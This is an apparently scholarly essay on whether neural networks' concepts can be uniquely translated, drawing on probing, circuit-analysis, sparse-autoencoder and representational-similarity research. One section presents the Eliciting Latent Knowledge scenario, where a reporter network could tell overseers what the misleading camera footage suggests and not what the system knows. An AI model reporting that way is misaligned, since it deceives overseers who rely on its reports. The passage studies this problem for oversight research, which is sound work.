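*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that another predictive model's internal states followed Kepler's rule relating the size of an orbit to how often the planet completes it. The fitted slope was −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in the rule. But any state that rises and falls in step with a planet will follow this rule, because the planet does. The result shows that the model matched the timing of each orbit accurately, which it could have done without a concept connecting one orbit with another.

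To support the claim that a network has an alien scheme, researchers would need groupings that predict its answers, including its mistakes, across tasks they hadn't used to find those groupings. If they needed new groupings for each task, a patchwork would be the better explanation. Many networks may fall between the two. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) finds that the competence of networks trained to forecast physical systems depends on the physical conditions, and that high average accuracy can hide this. Such a network might have a consistent scheme under some conditions and rely on shortcuts under others, so researchers who had translated its concepts under one set of conditions would have to check the translation again under another.

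## Whether full access to a network settles its translation

Two research groups with access to every weight of a network can still give different descriptions of what it does. Their disagreement might be a case of underdetermination, which more evidence would resolve, or it might be a case of what Quine called the indeterminacy of translation and remain even after all the evidence is in.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

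In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the Othello network that Chalmers used as an example. They gave it 20 million games, each written as a list of random legal moves. After training, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

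Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfectly accurate.

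| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Slightly more than half of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would have done about as well as the linear probe for colours.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into colours and back, so both descriptions contain the same information about the board. But "mine" is a better label than "black" for the direction that the successful linear probe found, because that direction picks out black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns. The label "black" would fit it on only half of the turns. Researchers can discover this by comparing the two players' turns, so the choice of label is a case of underdetermination.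 The non-linear probe's success with colours doesn't count against "mine", because a probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour by combining "mine" with the turn.

Both groups also altered the activations to make the network treat a disc as having changed colour, then counted the mistakes in its predicted legal moves for the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations gradually until the non-linear probe's output matched the new colour, which left an average of 0.12 mistakes. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction, which left an average of 0.10. Without these changes, the average was 2.72.

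These scores don't decide between the two readings, because turning a black disc white on a given turn also changes whether it is "mine". How the second method works is more informative, because the same "mine" direction has to make a disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns, which a direction for "black" would not do. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that use only the current player's earlier moves, and others that use only the opponent's. If the network tracked black and white, we would expect to find parts that always use one colour's moves.

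People watching a game of Othello naturally describe it in terms of black and white, and Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The finding that networks trained on Othello represent the board at all has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

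The "mine" reading doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often arrives at the correct legal moves before the layer where probes can first read the whole board correctly. But changing the represented board late in the game changes the predicted moves as expected. The network may therefore use a shortcut as well as the board. A researcher who described the shortcut and one who described the board could each be right about part of the network.

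Nanda and colleagues also imagine a case that more evidence might not settle. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two bodies, and one of its neurons always equals the square of the distance between them. We could say that the neuron represents the distance in an unusual code, or the squared distance in a simple one. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the second description makes the later steps easier to follow. But each quantity determines the other, and no measurement could distinguish the two descriptions. If this is indeterminacy, it is harmless, because neither description would mislead a reader about the bodies or the network.

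### Three accounts of one calculation

A more technical dispute concerned networks that learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two of these shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group, and call combining two of them multiplication.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier accounts of how such networks find the answer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights combine the entries of one kind of matrix.

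Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed instead that the network sorts shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to the third position. Their evidence was that a neuron receives nearly the same input from every shuffle in a class. The neuron's inputs from the two shuffles being combined cancel out when the correct answer belongs to a certain set, and otherwise the neuron favours answers outside that set.

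Wu and colleagues found that both groups were right about the individual neurons, but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In their own account of the simplest case, the network assigns a different number to each of the five places. Each neuron checks one possible move, such as the move from place 1 to place 3. It takes the number of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 3, and subtracts the number of the place where the first shuffle puts the card from place 1. If the combined shuffle moves that card to place 3, these are the same place and the result is zero. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that includes this move. If the result is negative, the neuron outputs zero and has no effect.

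The correct answer loses nothing, because all five of its moves give zero. A wrong answer's five results also sum to zero, since the number of each place is added once and subtracted once, but they can't all be zero. At least one must therefore be positive, so every wrong answer loses something. The network finds the correct answer by ruling out the others.

This account also explains why networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete set for the first kind needs only 25 neurons, one for each possible move, while a complete set for the second needs 100.

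To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. A program uses an account to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which that network scores each correct answer above the alternatives. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right too. An account that captures how the network works should let the program prove high accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

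They trained 100 networks. Using the coset account, they could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Using their own account, they could guarantee 50.4% on average, with results near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing this guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair of inputs. They found that many of the networks where it failed departed from their account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it required.

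As Wu and colleagues say, a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an account, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a proof may be too pessimistic. But the earlier evidence for the coset account was also weak. Stander and colleagues had tested it by altering the networks' activations, and when Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network to which the account could not apply, the results pointed in the same direction.

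The dispute was therefore a case of underdetermination, and evidence already in the weights largely resolved it. A choice of wording remains, because the same arithmetic can be described as matrix operations or as a procedure for ruling out moves, and no experiment will favour either description. Wu and colleagues don't claim to fully explain the networks that don't fit their account, which are about half of the total.

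### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Researchers in these disputes compared only the readings they had thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search for all the readings that pass standard tests. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", so it outputs yes when exactly one input is on.

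Different algorithms can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then outputs yes if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether the first input is on without the second and whether the second is on without the first, then outputs yes if either condition holds. Their outputs are always the same, but their intermediate steps differ.

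Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still gave all the right answers on their own. They then labelled every neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit could be labelled in 535.8 ways, which gives 45,543 labelled circuits for one tiny network.

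The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like one algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input. It found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network with a valid reading had at least two labelled circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each. But even in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

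These numbers partly reflect how lenient the tests are, so they support Quine less than they seem to. The first search tests whether a circuit can do the job after everything else has been deleted, not what it contributes to the intact network. Two circuits may both contribute to the same job in the intact network, so descriptions of them wouldn't contradict each other. Similarly, two explanations that place the same step in different neurons can both be true, because a network can calculate something in one layer and copy it to the next.

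The labels also leave out information, since they reduce each activation to on or off. This matters, for example, in a network that someone could build by hand. The first of its two hidden neurons adds the two inputs, the second is 1 only when both inputs are on, and the output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
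| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We could read the first neuron as "at least one input is on" or as "how many inputs are on". To test these readings, we can turn both inputs on and then reset the first neuron from 2 to 1. On the first reading, the output should stay the same, because a value of 1 still means that at least one input is on. But the output falls from 0 to −1, which is a reason to prefer "how many inputs are on". A researcher who counts every output below one half as "no" would miss this change, and both readings would pass her test.

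Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests of this general kind, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since doing so didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. How many of the 45,543 readings would pass stricter tests is an open question.

They also consider the possibility that no test will ever leave just one explanation. They compare this to classical mechanics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations make the same predictions. The comparison applies only to explanations that predict the same result for every possible change to the network. The two readings of the hand-built neuron predict different results for some changes, so they show underdetermination. Explanations in terms of distance and squared distance do predict the same results,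 but they are easy to convert into each other.

### A map that can find any algorithm

The second search by Méloux and colleagues used a common test called an interchange intervention. Suppose we think a network decides whether four items form two matching pairs by first checking whether items one and two are the same. We run the network on one set of items, replace the part of its state that we think holds the result of this check with the same part from a run on different items, and let the network continue. If we are right, the network should answer as if the check had given the other run's result.

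A network usually spreads such a result across many neurons. Researchers therefore convert its state into new coordinates, make the replacement there, and convert the state back. They normally allow only linear conversions, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, allowing any reversible conversion makes every algorithm for a task perfectly match every network that performs it.

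The proof relies mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different states at each layer. A conversion can then identify the input from the state, calculate what the algorithm would have calculated by that point, and store the result in a separate coordinate. The second is that every possible answer can be reached from some state of each layer. After the replacement, the conversion can therefore choose a state that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order, and that it already gives the right answers.

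Their experiments suggest that even the last assumption isn't always needed in practice. Language models had to complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a powerful enough conversion, this algorithm matched untrained language models with 100% accuracy in the interchange test. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well.

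An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the conversion itself must have supplied one. Sutter and colleagues found further support for this when they tested a conversion on sentences with names it had not been trained on, and it did badly. It had apparently learned to produce the right results for particular names rather than found a step in the model's own calculation.

However, by the theorem, a perfect conversion exists for all inputs, including those with new names. If the only standard for a translation is that it fits every interchange test, then every algorithm has a perfect translation and nothing makes one of them correct. This doesn't prove that translation is indeterminate, because the standard lets the translation itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network. A linguist could likewise make any foreign speaker appear to be a good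 mathematician by using a translation manual that computes the answers and attributes them to him.

The non-linear probe for black and white discs raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since it could have calculated the colours from "mine" and the turn. A control for probes that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, and that Barez and colleagues recommend, suggests that researchers could apply the same kind of conversion to an untrained network and count only the improvement after training. In the experiment with names, the most powerful conversions would then show no improvement, because they did perfectly on untrained models. Linear conversions would show a large one, because in the largest model they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their results roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task.

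Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear conversions for this reason, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear conversions sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may also supply some of the answers. Researchers who used only linear conversions could miss some of the information in a network, because there is growing evidence that networks store some of it in non-linear ways.

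More interchange tests won't solve this problem, since the perfect conversions would pass them all. Researchers need a rule about how much computation a conversion may do, just as Lewis needed naturalness in addition to what speakers say. A reasonable rule would exclude many of the rival algorithms, and researchers could compare the rest in the usual way. The theorem shows that such a rule is necessary, but leaves open whether several algorithms would remain.

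### Dictionaries from different starting points

A sparse autoencoder translates a whole layer at once by producing a dictionary of features. Its training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. If a network has one true list of features and the method finds it, the dictionaries should differ only in the order of their entries.

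Each dictionary entry has one direction that detects a feature and another that adds it back into the sum. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if both its directions matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For a small language model, with about 32,000 entries per dictionary, 42% were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, 30% were shared. When they compared nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in the other eight.

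Many of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the entry was active. The most similar entry in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. On average, though, entries that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to explain.

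The percentages also depend on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Standard autoencoders, which penalise the size of the activations, agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. In earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries and the standard design, more than 90% of entries were shared. The results therefore don't show that 70% of a network's features have no definite identity.

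Two dictionaries with different entries contradict each other only if each is presented as a list of all the features the network uses and nothing else. If they are incomplete, both can be correct, just as two field guides to the same wood can list different mushrooms. Researchers can then combine the dictionaries, and each entry can keep its translation.

But the dictionaries might also divide the same states differently. Suppose one has separate entries for "white cap" and "spots", while the other has an entry for "white spotted cap" and others for plain caps. Each can reconstruct the network's state as a sum of different parts. Similarly, a grammarian could divide the Japanese phrase for five oxen in two ways without changing the meaning of the whole.

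Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, rather than a universal list of the features the network really uses. Their results support this for present autoencoders, but they don't show that a network has no preferred division, because Paulo and Belrose compared the entries' directions and explanations, not the effects of altering the entries. If later layers responded to spots in the same way whatever the colour of the cap, that would be a reason to prefer the dictionary with a separate entry for spots. If the two dictionaries did equally well on every such test, the division would be indeterminate, although each entry might still have a clear translation.

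### Two translators that agree in training

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a translation problem with higher stakes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Researchers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the predictor's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people can check the answer.

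Two different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator, which states what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage. As long as the footage isn't misleading, both give the same answers. But suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the predictor represents the theft, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator will report that it is still there.

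This is underdetermination, since the reporters give different answers in some cases and only one of them reports what the predictor represents. More training data of the same kind will not separate them, because they give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly from the footage. The researchers could stage some thefts themselves, so that they knew the truth even when the footage was misleading. This would rule out the simple human simulator, but not a reporter that simulates a person who knows about all the staged tricks. That reporter would still give the wrong answer when the theft involved a trick nobody had thought of.

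With full access to both networks, an inspector could also test the reporter by altering the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond while leaving the predicted footage unchanged. This should change the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. However, she would first have to find the part representing the diamond, and she wanted a reporter because she couldn't read the predictor's state herself.

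## Whether separately trained systems reach the same concepts

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often produce different dictionaries. Separately trained networks can differ even more, because they may have different numbers of neurons and learn from different data. If they still grouped things the same way, a researcher who had translated one network could reuse her work on the next. But the networks' shared groupings might not match people's, and even two systems with identical groupings might represent different things.

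### Concepts as positions

The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that a concept in a neural network is a position in the space of its activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that on this view two networks would never share a concept, as Calvo Garzon (1999) recounts in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*. If one network has three neurons in the relevant layer and another has ten, a position has three coordinates in the first and ten in the second. Even if both layers have the same number of neurons, their fourth neurons may respond to different things. Only identical networks would have the same positions, and no two brains are identical.

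Churchland replied that a position's content depends on where it lies relative to the network's other positions and on what it is causally connected to in the network's surroundings. Similarly, two maps can use different grids and still show the same distances between towns.

Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell based a measure on the first part of this reply. In their example, one network has a single neuron and represents three items, A, B and C, by the activations 0, 50 and 100. Another has two neurons and represents the same items by (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). We can't compare 50 with (30, 30), but we can compare the distances between items in one network with the distances between the same items in the other.

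| Items | Distance in the one-neuron network | Distance in the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 means that a straight line converts one column exactly into the other. Laakso and Cottrell then trained networks to name colours. The networks had one to ten neurons in the middle layer and received the colours in different numerical codes, but their distances still correlated highly. Neuroscientists comparing a model with a brain face a similar problem, since they don't know which unit of the model corresponds to which recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a similar solution in *Representational Similarity Analysis*.

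Fodor and Lepore also objected that people learn their concepts from different experiences. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may both recognise dogs, but they will associate very different things with them. Calvo Garzon points out that the colour experiments didn't address this objection, because all the networks learned from versions of the same data. He predicted that networks trained on very different samples would match poorly. For example, one network might learn to add from five pairs of numbers spread evenly over the range, and another from fourteen pairs bunched together. He didn't train these networks, but researchers have since compared much larger ones that learned from different data.

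### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, and networks trained on either converge on the same model of that world.

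To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared a model that processes only pictures with one that processes only text. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures to which the image model gave the most similar activations, then did the same for its caption using the language model. The score is the share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs. For example, if a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

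Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models. They also compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The highest agreement score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

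They give three informal reasons to expect convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer ways to do all of them well, a larger network is more likely to find the best way, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. For two events a and b, let P(a, b) be the probability that they occur close together. Their similarity is then

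K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose snow and sledges each occur 10% of the time, and occur together 4% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 1% of the time. They therefore occur together 4 times as often as expected, and their similarity is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, which is 2. Some common training methods teach a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best solution gives each observation a vector such that the dot product of two vectors equals the similarity of their observations, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, then two pictures occur together as often as the two matching sentences, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences arrive at the same similarities.

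Like the theorem about natural latents, the argument works only if both systems learn from data with the same statistics. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks will agree only as far as their data contain the same information. In a small test, longer captions brought language models closer to image models.

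*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the Platonic version and defends a weaker claim of alignment. It objects, among other things, that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events because such a distribution isn't a representation. This seems uncharitable, because the formula for K describes a particular representation of such a distribution, and networks could converge on that. Experiments would have to show whether real networks do.

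### How much do the models agree?

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the field "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for scoring similarity. Some of these methods favour large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated networks can get a positive score just because their layers contain many neurons compared with the number of test items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match will be higher by chance.

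To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture had the wrong caption, and recalculated the score many times. They counted only similarity above what shuffling could produce. After this correction, measures that depend on the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising with model size. Different networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging only on "who is near whom". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates shared relations from shared distances, and finds more evidence of convergence in the relations.

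But even the agreement about neighbours may be quite loose. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that 1,024 pictures is a very small collection. If it contains only a few cars, both models will pick the same cars as neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the image model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may pick a caption that mentions the same make.

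Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with larger collections. For one image model and one language model, the score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between image and language models stayed steady. So the models agree about broad categories but not about which members of a category are most alike.

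The trend that Huh and colleagues reported has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures. Recent models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer matched an image model correspondingly better, although the trend partly continued for scores on two older language tests.

Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, and even then it stayed below the agreement between two image models. This suggests that missing information isn't the only cause of the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models arrange fine details differently. If so, we would expect more disagreement within single categories. But when they compared the order of all the distances, image and language models agreed 51–58% as well as two image models did overall, and 77–85% as well within single categories.

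Disagreement about neighbours is also poor evidence that concepts are untranslatable. A model that groups cars photographed from the same angle may still distinguish their makes, but give make less weight. Similarly, if one person sorts a box of photographs by date and another sorts it by place, each can understand the other's order. These results count against the idea that all networks are converging on one measure of similarity, but a network without that measure can still have concepts we can name.

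*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, differed measurably in their representations. Fodor and Lepore were right that we shouldn't expect separately trained networks to be identical, but there is good evidence that they share broad categories, even when one learned from pictures and another from text.

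### Translating without a dictionary

Most measures of similarity require each item in one system to be matched with its counterpart in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to do without such pairs. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two of these models usually give the same passage completely different lists.

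The vec2vec method trains on a million embeddings from each of two models, all made from different passages. It learns to convert one model's embeddings into a shared space and then into the other model's embeddings. A second network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, and the converter learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. The converter also has to recover the original embedding when it converts there and back, and to preserve the relations between passages. For one pair of models, the full method found the right passage 91% of the time, but removing any one of these requirements reduced this to zero.

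Jha and colleagues tested the method on new passages, in batches of 8,192. For each converted embedding, they checked whether the closest real embedding in the other model came from the same passage. When they converted embeddings from a model called Granite to one called GTR, the closest embedding came from the same passage 99% of the time. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries. The results for some other pairs are weaker evidence, because the two models were derived from the same earlier model and their embeddings already matched without conversion.

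How well the method works depends on the number of embeddings, the kind of text and the models that produced the embeddings. For one pair of models, it found the right passage 81% of the time when one collection had only 50,000 embeddings, but 1% of the time with 10,000. It was trained on questions and encyclopaedia articles, and its success on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. It did worse with CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, and some conversions to and from CLIP failed almost completely. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

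In one respect, vec2vec starts with less information than Quine's linguist, who can watch what happens around a speaker and question him. The converter uses only the pattern of similarities among the passages in each collection, with no information about the subject of any passage or what was happening when someone wrote it.

In the example of A, B and C, we can't tell from the distances which item is A and which is C. B is exactly halfway between A and C in the one-neuron network, so if we exchanged A and C in the two-neuron network, its distances would become 58, 80 and 42, but the correlation with the first network would still be 0.91. A large collection of passages is much less symmetrical. It may have many passages about football, few about beekeeping, and some that connect beekeeping with farming but not with football. If both collections are uneven in the same way, few other ways of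 matching them will preserve the pattern of distances, so the pattern can be enough to match them.

A linguist facing an unknown community couldn't rely on this. Jha and colleagues knew that both collections were text in the same language, and took the passages from the same source. Speakers of an unknown language might talk about different subjects, or about the same subjects in very different proportions. If the conversion failed, she wouldn't know whether the speakers had strange concepts or just talked about different things.

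The experiments also don't resolve Quine's rabbit problem. A conversion counts as correct if it matches the other model's embedding of the same passage. If we reinterpret a passage about rabbits as one about undetached rabbit parts, we reinterpret both of its embeddings, and the conversion is as accurate as before. The experiments do bear on Quine's claim about whole sentences, because two rival translation manuals would have to match the same passage with different passages. The success of vec2vec makes such rivals less likely between models of this kind, but Jha and colleagues looked for one conversion that worked and didn't search for another that worked equally well.

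### Do people make the same judgements?

Even if separately trained networks learn similar concepts, those concepts may differ from people's. To compare networks with people, researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model picks which of three objects is least like the other two. From many such choices, researchers can work out which properties of the objects influence the answers.

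Two studies published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 came to different conclusions. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, including one that also accepts pictures. Sixty-six dimensions accounted well for the choices. These dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects much as human judgements do. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner and colleagues made a similar comparison for a network trained to classify images. Its choices depended more on how things looked, and less on what they were, than people's did. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but a direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences.

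The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different kinds of model. A language model learns from people's descriptions of objects, so it has many chances to pick up human groupings, while an image classifier learns only from pixels and labels. The second study also gives a reason to distrust names for dimensions that look right. If a dimension is highest for lions, dogs and horses, a researcher will probably call it "animal", though it might depend on fur and have low values for frogs.

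Colour is another case of agreement. Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colour words in roughly the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. They got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. A system can therefore learn how colours are related without seeing them. A Mini-English speaker, who lacks colour words, might also work out this arrangement from other people's remarks, but he would probably still lack our concept of red.

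Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may also resemble people because engineers often try to build systems that reason or perform as people do, and keep the designs that succeed. Agreement between today's networks and people is therefore weaker evidence about what any capable system would learn than it would be if engineers had not sought it.

A high score may also arise because different features vary together in the test items. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how comparisons of this kind can mislead researchers about the mechanism. Suppose every fruit in a test is either round and red or long and yellow. A network that sorts by colour and a person who sorts by shape will produce the same distances between fruits, and only a yellow apple or a red banana would reveal the difference.

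### Patterns people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues found that networks can succeed by using patterns that people don't notice. Researchers already knew that changes too small for people to see can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to a set of training images and gave each image the label that the changes had led a network to assign. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled, since a dog might be labelled as a cat. But a network trained only on this set classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about what was in the photographs.

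Changes to an input that are designed to fool one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning similar patterns that people can't see. If so, networks can agree with one another where they disagree with people, so agreement between networks, however strong, would not show that their concepts are human ones.

Later work limits how far this result extends. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that such patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit one way of training rather than something every good network would learn. They may still be translatable, since someone who can't see a pattern in a photograph may be able to describe it, for example as a fine texture that is more common in pictures of frogs.

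Networks can also describe a familiar system with unfamiliar variables. Boyuan Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks to predict videos of moving objects and estimated how many variables the predictions required. One video showed a double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. The method's estimate was close to four, and it found four variables that worked for prediction. Two of them roughly matched the angles, but Chen and colleagues couldn't identify the other two, even after comparing them with speeds, energies and various combinations.

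The network's unfamiliar variables may be mixtures of familiar ones rather than alien concepts. For example, a single pendulum has an angle θ and a speed ω. A network could instead store u = θ + ω and w = θ − ω, measured in suitable units. Neither u nor w has an ordinary name, but together they contain the same information, since θ = (u + w)/2 and ω = (u − w)/2. A more complicated reversible mixture would be just as good for prediction but much harder to recognise. When Chen and colleagues restarted their program, it found the same number of variables each time, but not the same ones.

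The physicists' variables and the network's variables can therefore both describe the pendulum's state completely, even if no single variable in one set matches a single variable in the other. Such a translation converts the whole set of variables at once. It resembles converting between distance and squared distance, except that the conversion may be too complicated for anyone to find. If researchers did find it, they could translate any statement about the network's four variables into a statement about angles and speeds, though possibly a very long one.

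### The same distances with different contents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even a perfect match between two networks' geometries wouldn't tell us what either network represents. They use a problem from Fodor about a state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but also occurs when she sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, but it might instead represent "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case there is no mistake. If two networks both respond to badly lit horses in this way, their geometries will match whichever description is right.

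Landau and Keren think the correction by Gröger and colleagues shows that the philosophical problem has practical consequences. But the correction addresses a different problem. It shuffles the items to remove agreement due to chance, and Fodor's problem would remain even if the agreement were perfect and none of it were due to chance.

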